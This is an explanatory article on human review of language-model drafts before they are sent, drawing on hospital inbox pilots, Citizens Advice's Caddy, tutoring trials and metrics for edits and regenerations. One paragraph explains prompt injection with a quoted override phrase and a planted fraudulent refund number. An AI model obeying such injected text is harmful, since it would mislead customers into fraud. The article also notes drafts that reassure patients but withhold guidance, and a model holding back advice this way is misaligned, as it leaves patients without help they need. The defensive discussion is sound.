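# Human review of language-model messages before they are sent: editing rates, delay and safety

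## How a draft becomes a sent message

In pre-send review, a person checks a message written by a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, before the recipient sees it. The reviewer decides whether the draft goes out, and in what form. The recipient, who may be a patient, pupil, client or customer, gets only the final text. Hospitals, tutoring companies, advice charities and customer-support centres use versions of this arrangement, often under the looser name "human in the loop".

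The practice is older than language models. Translators have corrected the output of translation programs since the early decades of machine translation, which they call post-editing, and in 1966 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences weighed its cost against that of ordinary translation. Translation researchers also came to score programs by how much of their output a person had to change. Google's Smart Reply, released in 2015, put three short answers under an incoming email, and the user could tap one or change it. Unlike a post-editor, whose job is to work on the machine's text, the user could also ignore all three and type a reply.

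### One message from start to finish

Two American hospital systems have published enough detail to trace a message from draft to sending. *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* (Garcia, Ma and colleagues, 2024) describes a pilot of drafted replies to patients' online messages at Stanford Health Care in the summer of 2023. *Prompt engineering with a large language model to assist providers* (Afshar, Gao and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar pilot that UW Health in Wisconsin started with 27 physicians in April 2023. Both hospital systems keep their patient records in Epic's software, and both used drafts written by OpenAI's GPT-4.

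At Stanford, the software set aside patient messages that were not in English, had an attachment, or had been sent by someone else on the patient's behalf. A cheaper model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, sorted the rest into general questions, test results, medications and paperwork. Each category had its own prompt, the written instructions for the drafting model.

The system then assembles the context for the prompt. Stanford's prompt contained the patient's message, a few facts from the record such as name, age and allergies, and the note from the last clinic visit. UW Health's templates could also pull in medicines and laboratory results. The model has no information about the patient beyond what is in the prompt. If the answer is in a note from two years ago, the draft will probably miss it, and only a reviewer who remembers the patient or opens the record will notice.

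GPT-4 then writes the draft, which at UW Health could be up to 500 tokens, or a few hundred words. Of the 12,844 messages that Stanford's clinicians answered during the pilot, 9,621 (75%) had a draft available. The exclusion rules account for most of the messages without drafts, and technical limits, such as too little computing capacity, account for another 627.

In a hospital inbox, the draft then waits beside the patient's message until a clinician opens both, and it can become outdated before then. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication*, a study of physicians using such a system, includes a draft in which the model wrote to a patient that no test results were available yet. That could stop being true before a physician reads the draft. In a live chat the delay is much shorter, but the recipient is at the screen waiting for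 a reply.

The reviewer reads the message and the draft and checks one against the other. Tone and length are visible on the page. Facts are harder, since confirming a dose or a benefit rule means opening the record or the source, and nothing in the interface forces anyone to do that. The reviewer then has up to four options:

- **Approve.** The draft goes out as it stands.
- **Edit.** The reviewer changes part of the draft and sends the result.
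- **Regenerate.** The reviewer discards the draft and asks the model for another, sometimes with a new instruction.
- **Replace.** The reviewer ignores the draft and writes the message from scratch.

Edits range from deleting an emoji to rewriting nearly the whole draft. The draft about test results was 103 words long, much of it about knee and elbow pain, while the physician's own reply was 59 words. In another case from the same study, the physician kept the first paragraph word for word and added details about the patient to the second. Regenerating a draft can produce a different text because these models choose their words partly at random. Epic ran UW Health's model at a "temperature" of 1, which allows a fair amount of randomness, so running the same prompt again would usually produce a somewhat different text. Not every system has a button for regenerating drafts. Stanford's clinicians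 chose between "start with draft" and "start blank reply", and those who picked the draft could still delete all of it.

Finally, the message goes out and the system keeps a record. At UW Health, it goes out on the clinician's behalf. Stanford's audit logs recorded when a clinician last opened a message, when they clicked a reply button and when they pressed send, which let the researchers separate reading time from writing time. A fuller log also stores the draft, the reviewer's action and the final text together, so changes can be checked later. But apart from the time stamps, the entry is the same whether the reviewer checked the draft for two minutes or only glanced at it before approving.

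The simplest form of the practice leaves no record of what was edited. Someone asks a general chatbot for a text, copies it, changes it or doesn't, and pastes it into an email or a leaflet. In *Mapping Practice-Based Signals of Generative AI in Psychiatric Care*, an interview-style study of Korean psychiatrists, one respondent described having a chatbot outline educational materials for patients and caregivers, with an expert reviewing the result before they saw it. But the draft stays in the chatbot's history and the final version is stored in another system. Nothing links the two, so nobody can work out how often people who do this change the text or what they miss.

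### Who reviews, and whether they must

The term "human in the loop" doesn't specify who checks a message or whether it can be sent unchecked. Researchers who use the reporting checklist that accompanies *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) must state whether a person reviewed, edited or approved each output, whether that happened before participants saw it, and who that person was.

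Stanford and UW Health used optional drafts, so clinicians could start from the model's text or ignore it. Most of what researchers know about drafted patient messages concerns optional drafts. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found 35 studies of such drafts from 2023 to 2025, but most used simulated or de-identified messages instead of a live inbox.

Optional drafts are also used inside organisations. At England's Department for Education, a central team of policy experts spends much of its time answering questions from regional officers. The consultancy dxw built the experts an assistant that searches the guidance and points to the relevant passages. The team first tried it on old questions while researchers watched, then for a fortnight on new ones as they came in. dxw's *Experimenting with generative AI to support delivery officers at DfE* (2026)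 reports that the authoritative, heavily referenced answers that suited the experts were a poor basis for replies to generalists, who needed something they could take in quickly. Features that help a reviewer check a draft may not suit its recipient. A later version of the assistant used different voices for different parts of the answer.

Under mandatory review, a draft reaches the recipient only if a reviewer approves it. The reviewer can be the person who talks to the recipient. In a British trial of supervised mathematics tutoring, *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), tutors had to approve, edit or rewrite every message before the pupil saw it. Such a reviewer can see the whole conversation and may know the pupil from earlier sessions, but they may have no expertise to draw on beyond their own, and nobody checks their decisions.

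Alternatively, a second person, usually someone more senior, can check the draft. This adds a handover and a queue. It makes most sense where the person talking to the recipient could not reliably tell a good answer from a bad one, as in advice work done by trainees and volunteers.

### Caddy

Citizens Advice is a network of charities that gives free advice in England and Wales on issues such as benefits, debt and housing. Stanford Law School's *How AI is Augmenting Human-Led Legal Advice at Citizens Advice* describes how trainee advisers used to handle hard cases by messaging a supervisor, who picked out the legal issues and suggested what to do. As demand grew, there were too few experienced supervisors, and clients waited. The Citizens Advice group that covers Stockport, Oldham, Rochdale and Trafford built a prototype assistant in about four weeks, according to *Building Caddy*, the Scottish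 Council for Voluntary Organisations' write-up of a session with the group's Stuart Pearson. Since 2024 Citizens Advice has developed it further with the Incubator for Artificial Intelligence (i.AI), a UK government team that builds AI tools for public services.

Suppose a client rings about a benefit claim. The adviser types a question to Caddy in the office's ordinary chat program. Caddy searches approved sources, chiefly GOV.UK and Citizens Advice's own reference material, and hands what it finds to a language model, which in March 2025 was Anthropic's Claude. The model writes an answer from those passages and adds links to them. (The technique is retrieval-augmented generation; it ties the answer to documents that somebody maintains, though the model can still misread them.)

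The answer goes to a supervisor before the adviser can see it. The supervisor has a text box and two buttons, thumbs up and thumbs down. After a thumbs up, the adviser receives the answer along with anything the supervisor has added. After a thumbs down, according to the tool's documentation, *Introducing Caddy*, the adviser sees the supervisor's comments but not the rejected draft. The adviser then explains the answer to the client in their own words, and the client never deals with Caddy directly.

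Caddy offers fewer actions than the full set of four. Stanford Law School writes that supervisors review, edit and approve, but Caddy's documentation lists only approving and rejecting. An "edit" may in practice be a note that accompanies the answer.

Keeping rejected drafts from the adviser is sensible, since a trainee who has read a confident wrong answer may find it hard to put aside. The weakness is that the supervisor is not on the call and knows the case only from what the adviser typed. A supervisor can see that an answer gets a benefit rule wrong, but if the adviser forgot to mention that the client lives with a partner, an answer that is wrong for that client may look fine. A milder form of this problem occurred in the pilot, where vague or incomplete questions produced worse answers. The adviser, who is talking to the client, has a better chance of catching this sort of mistake.

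*Caddy*, a government summary of the project, gives the main results of a randomised controlled trial. 80% of the responses were good enough to go to advisers without revision, and generating, validating and returning an answer took about four minutes. Advisers with Caddy were twice as likely to report confidence in their advice and 1.5 times as likely to resolve the client's issue.

Very little of the trial's design is public. The government summary does not give the sample size or specify whether randomisation was by adviser, office or call. UKAuthority's *i.AI to extend use of Caddy customer service AI assistant*, which draws on a blog post by i.AI's head of AI capability, Andreas Varotsis, adds that there was a control group and that the results came from more than 1,000 calls in which advisers used Caddy. It also describes one figure differently, reporting that advisers were 1.5 times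 as likely to *say* they could resolve the issue, which is a weaker result than resolving it.

The four-minute figure is hard to interpret without a baseline, and the published accounts disagree on what the baseline was. Stanford Law School describes a pilot of four to six weeks in six offices, in which response time fell from ten minutes to four. It calls this a 50% drop, but those figures give 60%. Newsio's *Phone waiting times for public services could be cut in half* (2025), a reprint of a Sky News report, reports that the average phone call fell from eight minutes to four. The length of a phone call and the time taken to answer an adviser's question are different measures. Some saving is plausible, but its size will remain uncertain until i.AI publishes the baseline.

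The 80% figure is the share of Caddy's answers that supervisors approved. Stanford Law School treats it as the share that were correct, but a supervisor can approve a wrong answer or hold back a correct one that is badly worded, and no independent check of the approved answers is public. Supervisors judged about one answer in five unfit to pass on as it stood, so the check was not a formality. It was also a bottleneck, and some advisers asked to approve low-risk answers themselves. In the more recent *Building better frontline services*, i.AI describes Caddy as sending responses for human checks "when needed".

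### Monitoring and training

People also check model output at other times, and these checks are easily mistaken for pre-send review. GOV.UK Chat, the British government's assistant for the public, answers users directly. In two public pilots, more than 10,000 people asked it 26,000 questions, according to Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) explains that the assistant's safeguards include automated monitoring, which flags possible problems for people to check. The user already has the answer by then, so this monitoring can prompt a correction or protect later users, but it cannot stop the original message.

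Human ratings in training are even further removed from review before sending. AI companies pay people to compare or score a model's answers, then adjust the model to produce more of what the raters preferred. Usually no recipient is waiting, and a rating changes future outputs without releasing or blocking any particular message. The buttons for rating and for approving a message can look identical. A supervisor's thumbs up in Caddy sends the answer, while a thumbs down at UW Health only recorded that a clinician disliked a draft. Afshar and colleagues counted those clicks to judge whether a rewritten prompt had improved the drafts.

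*Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (2026) describes a customer-support system that starts by making suggestions to human operators. Their feedback helps it learn which actions it can take without them, and it automates only those in which it has high confidence.

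## What review is meant to prevent

The safety argument for checking messages before they are sent is that a correction may come too late to prevent harm. A patient who is wrongly told that two medicines are safe together may take both within a minute, before seeing the hospital's correction. An audit a week later, like the monitoring of GOV.UK Chat, could protect only later patients.

The argument is weaker for messages whose errors do little harm. If a wrong answer about a parking permit leads to nothing worse than a second email, correcting it the next day works almost as well as checking it beforehand. The argument also depends on the reviewer recognising the error, and some errors look exactly like good advice.

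### Which errors a reviewer can see

Tone is the easiest thing to judge from the text alone. Suppose a widower tells a bereavement charity that he has stopped cooking for himself, and the draft opens with "Great question!" and five tips for easy meals. Even if every fact is right, he could feel that nobody had read what he wrote. Several studies covered by *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* counted unfriendly or biased wording as a potential harm, alongside wrong medical content.

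*AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* includes an exchange from a Dutch hospital in which the draft needed changes to both tone and substance. The patient had had norovirus and was due to send in a stool sample. The draft advised waiting until three weeks after the symptoms, when the virus should have cleared. The clinician's reply began with some sympathy about the stomach flu, named the test (calprotectin, a marker of inflammation in the gut) and advised waiting four weeks. Anyone could have added the sympathy, but the advice about timing came from someone who knew which test the patient was having.

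Reviewers often need to know the patient's situation to spot a false statement. Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses*, asked six clinicians at the Mayo Clinic to rate drafted replies to 51 patient messages, with access to the patients' records. One draft mentioned a medicine that was not in the patient's chart. Another told a patient to fast before a PSA test, a blood test used in prostate cancer, which a clinician could recognise as wrong without checking the record. In a third case, all three systems compared in the study recommended repeating the PSA test every six months. This was wrong for the patient, but only someone who knew the patient's situation could tell, because the advice sounds like ordinary follow-up.

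The same clinicians agreed with one another much more about empathy than about correctness. Their agreement averaged 0.61 for empathy and 0.25 for correctness, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Many of the disagreements were by only one point out of five, but correctness still seems harder to judge than empathy, even for people who have the record in front of them.

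Some leaks of private information are harder to spot than others. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) lists 59 types of error from drafts at Stanford. They include greeting the patient by the wrong name, which a reviewer should spot at once, and using another patient's data, which may look like an ordinary test result. A draft can also contain the right patient's data but go to the wrong reader. If a daughter writes from her father's account, a reply that mentions his HIV test tells her something he may have kept from her. Stanford's earlier pilot avoided part of this problem by excluding messages sent on a patient's behalf. Privacy errors are probably rare, since a physician who checked 100 of the Stanford drafts found none.

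Review is also meant to catch drafts that an attacker has steered. A language model reads instructions and ordinary content in the same stream, so a sentence planted in an email or a web page can act as an instruction. This is called prompt injection. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* gives a crude example, "ignore the previous instructions and do this instead", and recommends that developers test for it. An attacker could also hide a line in a page that a customer-support system searches, telling the model to give a fraudster's phone number for refunds. The resulting draft would be polite and relevant. A reviewer would notice nonsense or an obvious scam, but to catch this draft they would have to check the number against the company's own list.

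Omissions are the hardest errors to catch because the reviewer has to notice something that isn't there. Suppose a woman having chemotherapy writes that she feels shivery and has a temperature. The draft recommends rest and plenty of fluids, and suggests ringing the clinic if things don't improve. This would suit most people with a fever, but hers may be the first sign of a dangerous infection, and she should ring now. To see the problem, a reviewer needs to know that she is having chemotherapy and what a fever can mean during it. Missing warnings are hard to spot for the same reason. *Harm Reduction Strategies for Thoughtful Use of Large Language Models* describes a nurse who uses a model to draft wound-care instructions after minor surgery. The standard advice is fine unless the patient has an allergy noted elsewhere in the chart.

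A draft can omit the answer. Some of the Mayo clinicians complained that the drafts from Epic's built-in system offered a lot of reassurance but little guidance. Cao and colleagues suggest that the system may be cautiously avoiding recommendations it can't support. This failure is fairly safe if the reviewer adds the missing guidance, but less so if a reassuring message reaches someone who needed to be told to act.

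Omissions also seem to cause most of the serious harm. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) introduced a test built from 1,100 consultation tasks, in which a primary-care doctor asks a specialist for advice. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors by the AI systems tested.

There is some evidence that clinicians tend to reject drafts with visible errors but miss omissions. Chen and colleagues at Stanford ran an automated error checker over 1,570 drafts. It flagged 0.27 errors per draft among the 132 that clinicians had used and 0.69 among the rest. Wrong names, other patients' data and incomplete answers were less common in the used drafts, while failures to escalate care and missing advice about warning signs were slightly more common. That last difference is very uncertain, because it was about one percentage point or less, equivalent to one or two of the 132 used drafts, and fewer than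 half of the specific errors that the checker reported in a validation sample matched a physician's judgment. But the researchers expected this pattern, and it would be surprising if reviewers noticed a missing sentence as reliably as a wrong name.

### Expected harm per message

How much review can achieve depends on how often drafts go wrong and how badly. Let p, the error rate, be the share of drafts that contain an error that matters to the recipient, and let L be the average loss when such a draft goes out. Without review, the expected harm per message is

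**p × L**

Let d, the detection rate, be the share of erroneous drafts whose error the reviewer finds and corrects. With review, the expected harm is

**p × (1 − d) × L + harm from errors the reviewer adds + harm from delay**

Reviewers add errors, for instance by changing a correct dose, and a reply can wait in a queue until it is no longer useful. So review makes recipients safer only when it removes more harm (p × d × L) than it adds.

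Review can leave patients worse off when the mistakes it catches are minor. As an invented example, suppose one in ten drafts in a hospital inbox sends the patient to the wrong page of the hospital's website, wasting a few minutes that we value at £2. The expected harm is 0.1 × £2, or 20p a message. The mistake is easy to see, so the reviewer catches 90% of cases and reduces the expected harm to 2p, saving the average patient 18p. If waiting for the reviewer costs that patient more than 18p in inconvenience or worry, they would have been better off with the unchecked draft, even before counting the reviewer's pay.

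Now suppose that one draft in 2,000 fails to tell a patient to go to hospital, and that the average loss in those cases is £100,000. The expected harm is £50 per message, 250 times as much as for the mild error. The omission is hard to spot, so the reviewer catches only 20% of cases. This still prevents £10 of expected harm per message, more than fifty times what the good reviewer prevented by catching wrong web pages, but leaves the other £40.

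An overall detection rate is misleading when the same inbox contains both mild and severe errors. In 2,000 drafts, about 200 have the mild error and one has the severe error. The reviewer catches about 90% of the errors but prevents only about 20% of the harm. Staff at a service that reports only the first figure will think its review works very well. They would learn more by measuring detection separately for each kind of error, starting with those that could injure someone.

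Pricing an injury in pounds is uncomfortable, and a different figure for L would change the result. The service can use any unit, as long as it uses the same one for errors and for delay. The formula also compares reviewed drafts with unreviewed drafts, not with messages that people write themselves, which contain errors too. *First, do NOHARM* reports that in the randomised study that accompanied the test of consultation advice, 101 American generalist physicians performed better with AI help than with conventional resources.

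### How often drafts could do serious harm

The best-known attempt to measure this for patient messages comes from the Boston hospital group Mass General Brigham. It is now mainly of historical interest because it used GPT-4. In *The impact of responding to patient messages with large language model assistance*, Chen, Guevara and colleagues (2023) used 100 simulated cases of people with cancer. GPT-4 generated most of the cases from an oncologist's examples, and the oncologist then revised them. Each case included background from a fictional medical record and a message from the patient.

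Six oncologists each answered 26 messages by hand, then received 26 new ones, each with a GPT-4 draft to edit, without being told who or what had written the drafts. After each edit, they answered questions about the draft, including how much harm it could do if sent unchanged. Two oncologists assessed each of 56 drafts and one assessed each of the other 44, giving 156 assessments of 100 drafts.

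In 91 of the 156 assessments (58%), the oncologist found the draft acceptable without edits. In 11 they saw a risk of severe harm, and in one more a risk of death. The preprint's abstract gives the combined risk of severe harm or death as 11 out of 156 (7.7%), but the count should be 12, because the body of the paper lists the severe-harm and death cases separately. The percentage is correct for the combined total. Mass General Brigham's press release reports the two risks separately, as 7.1% and 0.6%.

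The hospital group reported that most of the dangerous drafts failed to tell the patient to seek care urgently. The Harvard AIM Program's *Responding to patient messages using LLMs*, a summary from the research group behind the study, adds that errors tended to come from poor clinical judgment and misjudging urgency rather than from wrong biomedical facts. A reviewer who checked only the facts in these drafts could have found no errors.

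The oncologists noticed some of the danger, since they made larger changes to the drafts they rated as more harmful. But the drafts also shaped what they sent. The replies they wrote from scratch averaged 34 words, the drafts 169 and the edited drafts 160. Edited replies contained more education and self-care advice than replies written from scratch, and were less likely to say what the doctor would do next. They may also have been less likely to send the patient for urgent evaluation, although that difference was statistically significant in only one of two analyses. If the difference was real, the review only partly corrected the weakness that made the drafts dangerous.

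The oncologists were rating potential harm in made-up cases, and nobody was hurt. They did not rate the replies they wrote themselves for harm, so there is no human rate to compare with the 7.7%. Readers can also easily confuse a draft that needs editing with a dangerous one. Chen and colleagues at Stanford (a different Chen) cite the Boston study and one other for the claim that leading models make clinically consequential errors in a third to a half of outputs. That claim is hard to reconcile with the Boston results unless every draft that an oncologist wanted to edit counts as a clinically consequential error.

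Newer studies give a wide range of figures, mostly for neighbouring tasks:

| Source | What people or systems judged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, Boston | GPT-4 drafts to simulated cancer patients | 7.7% of assessments: risk of severe harm or death |
| *A comparative evaluation of generative AI chatbots for patient-oriented advice* | 300 chatbot answers about painful diabetic nerve damage | 9.3% unsafe or potentially unsafe; 2% major |
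| Draelos and colleagues, as cited in *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) | Answers by four models to 222 patient questions | 5–13% unsafe, depending on the model |
| *First, do NOHARM* | Consultation advice from 24 AI systems | Potential for severe harm in up to 24.6% of cases |

The highest number, 24.6%, is an upper limit across systems and concerns advice to doctors, which involves harder cases than most patient messages. The 2% rate of major problems in the diabetes study is the closest match to the severe category in Boston. It is lower, but the questions, raters and definitions all differed, so we can't infer from it whether drafts have become safer since 2023.

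Studies of real inbox drafts are closer to the task, but they don't give a rate of harm. At Stanford, a physician found at least one error in 57 of 100 drafts. However, the researchers had deliberately included many drafts already flagged by their automated checker, and they counted a message that was too short as an error. At the Mayo Clinic, raters thought that about 70% of the drafts from the clinic's own systems needed no editing, compared with 28% of Epic's. Cao and colleagues did not count clinical errors systematically, and their examples of wrong advice came from comments that raters happened to leave. A hospital that wants to know p will have to measure it on its own drafts.

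### What Anthropic and OpenAI require

Anthropic and OpenAI, whose models wrote the drafts in Caddy and in the American hospital pilots, both put human review into their conditions of use. They revised those conditions in autumn 2026.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* requires a qualified person to "meaningfully review" a high-risk recommendation before it reaches an individual who might rely on it. The reviewer must have the authority to change the recommendation, enough training or experience to evaluate it, and a licence where the law requires one. They remain responsible for its accuracy, and the recipient must be told that AI was involved. The policy sets no minimum time or procedure for the review, so a service could argue that a doctor's quick glance was a meaningful review.

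The high-risk areas include law, medicine, personal finance, housing, employment and public benefits. Within them, a message needs review if it applies to a particular person. Explaining how a disease works is general information and needs no review, but interpreting someone's symptoms to advise on treatment does. Both kinds of message can appear in the same inbox, sometimes in the same draft. A similar distinction would apply to Caddy, between explaining a benefit rule and telling a client what to do about their claim. The list's education entry covers admissions, important exams, professional licences and discipline, but not ordinary tutoring.

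Anthropic bases the rule on the harm such uses can do to a person's health, legal rights, finances, livelihood or access to housing and services, and says that a qualified person should remain accountable. It does not require review for some decisions that are wholly in the individual's favour, such as paying an insurance claim. That makes sense for the individual, who loses little if the insurer pays by mistake. Anthropic gives a simpler reason for review in *I'm planning to launch a product using Claude*, a help page for developers, where it says that its safety features are "not failsafe" and that it wants its customers to act as a second line of defence.

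The scope of the rule has changed. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) limited the high-risk requirements to outputs that consumers see and excluded dealings between businesses. The current text applies to anyone who uses the company's products to make a high-risk recommendation, although the listed areas still concern advice to individuals or decisions about them. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes the changes to this part as clarification.

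OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit automating high-stakes actions in sensitive areas "without human review". The areas include medicine, law, education and essential government services, and the actions include any step that materially affects a person's rights, safety or access to services. The policies also forbid tools that give tailored advice that requires a licence, unless a licensed professional has "appropriate involvement". OpenAI doesn't define that phrase. A doctor who reads every message would surely satisfy it, but a company might argue that a doctor who designed the system and checks a sample does too. Anthropic's wording leaves less room for that argument because it specifies review before delivery.

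OpenAI gives broad reasons for its rules. It lists the rule on licensed advice under people's right to safety and security, and the rule on human review under their ability to make decisions about their own lives and reach critical services. Its guidance for users, *Responsible and safe use*, is more direct and recommends keeping a human in the loop for important work because ChatGPT can be inaccurate.

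OpenAI recommends that developers have a human review outputs before use wherever possible, especially in high-stakes fields. It also says reviewers should understand the system's limitations and have any information they need to verify the output. Caddy's supervisors never hear the client, so by that standard they lack some of the information they need.

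## How edits and regenerations are counted

A service can work out from its log what a reviewer changed in a draft, but usually not how carefully the reviewer read it. Researchers measure these changes in several ways, most of them borrowed from older work on machine translation and summaries. The measures can give very different results for the same edits, and none distinguishes corrections from changes made for taste.

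### Measuring a single edit

Suppose a patient asks a clinic how to take some new tablets, which they should take with food. The model drafts:

> You should not take these tablets with food. 🙂

Three reviewers each make one change to this draft. Asha deletes the emoji, Ben deletes "not" and Carla deletes "these". Only Ben's version is safe to send.

The simplest measure is the acceptance rate, the share of reviewed drafts that go out unchanged. Here it is zero, since all three reviewers changed something. Some services ignore very small edits. If this one ignores changes of up to two characters, Asha's edit counts as an acceptance and the rate rises to one in three. If it ignores changes of up to five characters, Ben's edit also counts as an acceptance. The service then records Ben, who reversed the medical advice, as having accepted the draft, and Carla, who removed a harmless word, as having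 edited it.

In the British tutoring trial, *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, ignoring one- and two-character edits raised the acceptance rate from 74.4% to 76.4%. This was reasonable because the researchers found that nearly all of those edits deleted or changed an emoji. It would be less reasonable in a service where a one-character edit could change a dose from 50 mg to 5 mg.

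Edit distance, also called Levenshtein distance, measures the size of the change. It is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns the draft into the sent message. Dividing it by the length of the draft gives the edit ratio:

**edit ratio = edit distance ÷ characters in the draft**

The draft above has 46 characters, including spaces. Ben removed three letters and a space, so his edit distance is 4 and his edit ratio is 4 ÷ 46, or about 9%. The ratio makes long and short drafts easier to compare, but it can exceed 100% if a reviewer adds a lot to a short draft.

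Word-overlap scores compare words instead of characters. BLEU, developed for machine translation, calculates the share of the draft's single words that also appear in the sent message, then does the same for runs of two, three and four words. It multiplies the four shares, takes the fourth root, and lowers the score if the draft is shorter than the sent message. For Asha's edit, counting the emoji as a word and ignoring the full stop, the shares are 8/9, 7/8, 6/7 and 5/6, which gives a BLEU score of 0.86. ROUGE, developed for summaries, has several versions. The simplest, ROUGE-1 recall, is the share of words in the sent message that were already in the draft.

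| Reviewer's change | Edit distance | Edit ratio | BLEU | ROUGE-1 recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asha deletes the emoji and the space before it | 2 | 4% | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Ben deletes "not" | 4 | 9% | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| Carla deletes "these" | 6 | 13% | 0.60 | 1.00 |

Asha's and Ben's edits differ by only two characters, but Asha's leaves the patient with the wrong instruction. BLEU separates the two more clearly, giving Ben's edit a lower score than Asha's, but only because a word in the middle of a sentence belongs to more runs of words than an emoji at the end. Carla's edit gets the lowest BLEU score of the three. ROUGE-1 recall gives a perfect score to any edit that only deletes text. A common variant that also penalises extra words in the draft gives all three edits 0.94.

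Other measures try to compare meaning. In *Using LLM-Generated Draft Replies to Support Human Experts*, Bach, Babic and colleagues (2024) studied drafted answers to technical questions at DNV, a company that inspects and certifies ships. They used software that represents each text as a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They also had GPT-4o rate how alike the draft and the reply were. These scores drop less when an expert says the same thing in other words. However, two sentences that differ only by "not" can still get a high similarity score because they are about the same subject. Bach and colleagues also point out that a draft can be a useful starting point even if the final reply looks very different.

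### Which drafts to count

An acceptance rate also depends on which drafts go into the denominator. Suppose a clinic's software generates 1,000 drafts in a month. Staff handle 200 of the messages by phone and send written replies to the other 800. They open the draft for 250 of those replies, start from it in 200 and send it unchanged in 150.

Those 150 messages are:

- 15% of the drafts generated
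- 19% of the replies sent with a draft available
- 60% of the drafts opened
- 75% of the drafts that staff chose to start from

The use rate is the share of replies with a draft available in which the writer started from the draft. Here it is 200 out of 800, or 25%. Using data from the same month, a company selling the software could advertise that staff send 75% of drafts unchanged, while a sceptical clinician could say that 85% of drafts never reach a patient in their original form.

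None of these figures predicts the rate under mandatory review. Staff who can ignore drafts will probably start from the ones that look good, so the 75% comes from a favourable selection. If a reviewer had to decide on all 1,000 drafts, the denominator would be clear, but the rate could be between 15% and 75%, or outside that range if reviewers behaved differently.

A study of replies to scammers gives an explicit definition. Siadati, Jafarian and Jafarikhah (2025), in *Send to which account?*, evaluated a system that emails scammers while posing as a victim, in the hope that they will reveal the bank accounts they use. A model from the ChatGPT family drafted each message, and a human operator looked at it before it went out. The researchers define the human acceptance rate as

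**unedited messages ÷ messages reviewed × 100**

The share of drafts sent unchanged covers only the 34 days of the study when operators were free to edit. Over those days, they sent 1,905 of 2,760 drafts unchanged, or 69%. On the other 120 days, operators looked at the messages but could not edit them. Including those 6,717 messages would have raised the share to 91%.

The acceptance rate varied widely with message length. Operators accepted unchanged 0.41% of the shortest messages, 72.83% of those with 51 to 200 characters, 49.25% of those with 201 to 500, and 2.08% of longer ones. Siadati and colleagues suggest that the short drafts were less useful or harder to match to what operators wanted. A service could change its overall acceptance rate a lot by asking the model for longer or shorter drafts.

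These figures can't all describe the same 2,760 drafts. A rate of 0.41% requires at least 241 short drafts, since one acceptance among fewer would give a higher percentage. Even if all the other drafts had been medium-length, the overall rate could not have exceeded 67%. The paper's breakdown by size of edit gives an even lower figure, with only about 42% of drafts unchanged. The difference between short and medium-length drafts is large enough that it is probably real, but the exact rates are doubtful.

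The paper's formula for average edit distance includes only edited messages. However, the reported median is zero, which would be impossible if every message counted had been edited, so the reported average of 14.4 characters must include unchanged messages. Averaged over the 855 edited messages alone, the same changes would come to about 46 characters per message.

Usage figures can also depend on which sessions are counted. *Tutor CoPilot* (Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 783 tutors at an American company that teaches mathematics by chat. Half the tutors could press a button during a session to get suggested replies, each based on a different teaching strategy. Pupils of these tutors were more likely to pass the short test at the end of a session (66% against 62%). Tutors used the tool about three times per session across all sessions in which they had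 access, or about ten times per session excluding the 70% in which they never opened it. The average across all sessions implies about 6,000 uses in total, but Wang and colleagues give the total only as "2,000+".

### Counting regenerations

Regenerations need a separate count. A draft that the reviewer discards has no final version to compare it with, so it has no edit distance, and many logs omit it.

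Suppose each draft is acceptable with probability *a*, regardless of what happened to earlier drafts, and the reviewer keeps regenerating until an acceptable one appears. The chance of exactly *k* regenerations is (1 − *a*)^*k* × *a*, and the expected number per message is

**(1 − a) ÷ a**

If *a*, the chance that the reviewer accepts a draft, is 0.75, the average number of regenerations per message is 0.25 ÷ 0.75, or about 0.33. For 300 messages, the reviewer would reject 75 of the first drafts, about 19 of the second, about 5 of the third and so on, for a total of about 100 regenerations. The model would have written 400 drafts. But if the log keeps only the last draft for each message, it will contain 300 drafts and no rejections, and the acceptance rate will look like 100% instead of 75%.

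The formula is too optimistic because drafts from the same model and prompt are not independent. A new draft may fix an awkward sentence, but every draft relies on the same training and information. If the prompt leaves out the patient's kidney disease, the fifth draft is based on no more information about it than the first.

Some messages are therefore much harder than others. Suppose that 80% of messages are easy, with a 90% chance that any draft is acceptable, and 20% are hard, with a 15% chance. The reviewer still accepts 75% of first drafts, but an easy message now needs 0.11 regenerations on average and a hard one needs 5.67. The average across all messages is 1.22, nearly four times the simple estimate. In practice, most reviewers would give up on a hard message and write the reply themselves.

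An experiment with mobile email shows how much the acceptance of drafts depends on the information the model has. In *Content-Driven Local Response*, Zindulka, Lehmann and colleagues (2025) asked 126 people to answer invented emails on their phones, with drafts from Llama 3 8B, a small and now well outdated model. Each participant got a briefing with facts for the reply that the model did not have, such as a date when they were unavailable. In the version of the app that drafted whole replies, participants accepted 71.98% of first drafts and otherwise asked for another. They rejected 51.47% of first drafts when they had given the model no instructions, but only 22.9% when they had typed a prompt. About 40% of people who were unhappy with an uninstructed draft started to add prompts, so their next draft was a response to new instructions.

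In the same experiment, a log of only the last drafts would omit the drafts that participants rejected. Participants sent 77.8% of the emails in this version without editing the draft they had accepted, but they had already rejected 28% of the first drafts. If they edited accepted first drafts about as often as later ones, they sent only about 56% of first drafts as the model wrote them.

Another version of the app had a button that asked the model to improve the whole email. Participants who used it requested an improved draft 1.35 times per email on average and accepted one 1.13 times, so perhaps only about 0.2 requests per email ended in a rejection. Some participants must have accepted one improvement and then asked for another. The average of 0.35 repeat requests per email is therefore misleadingly close to the 0.33 from the formula.

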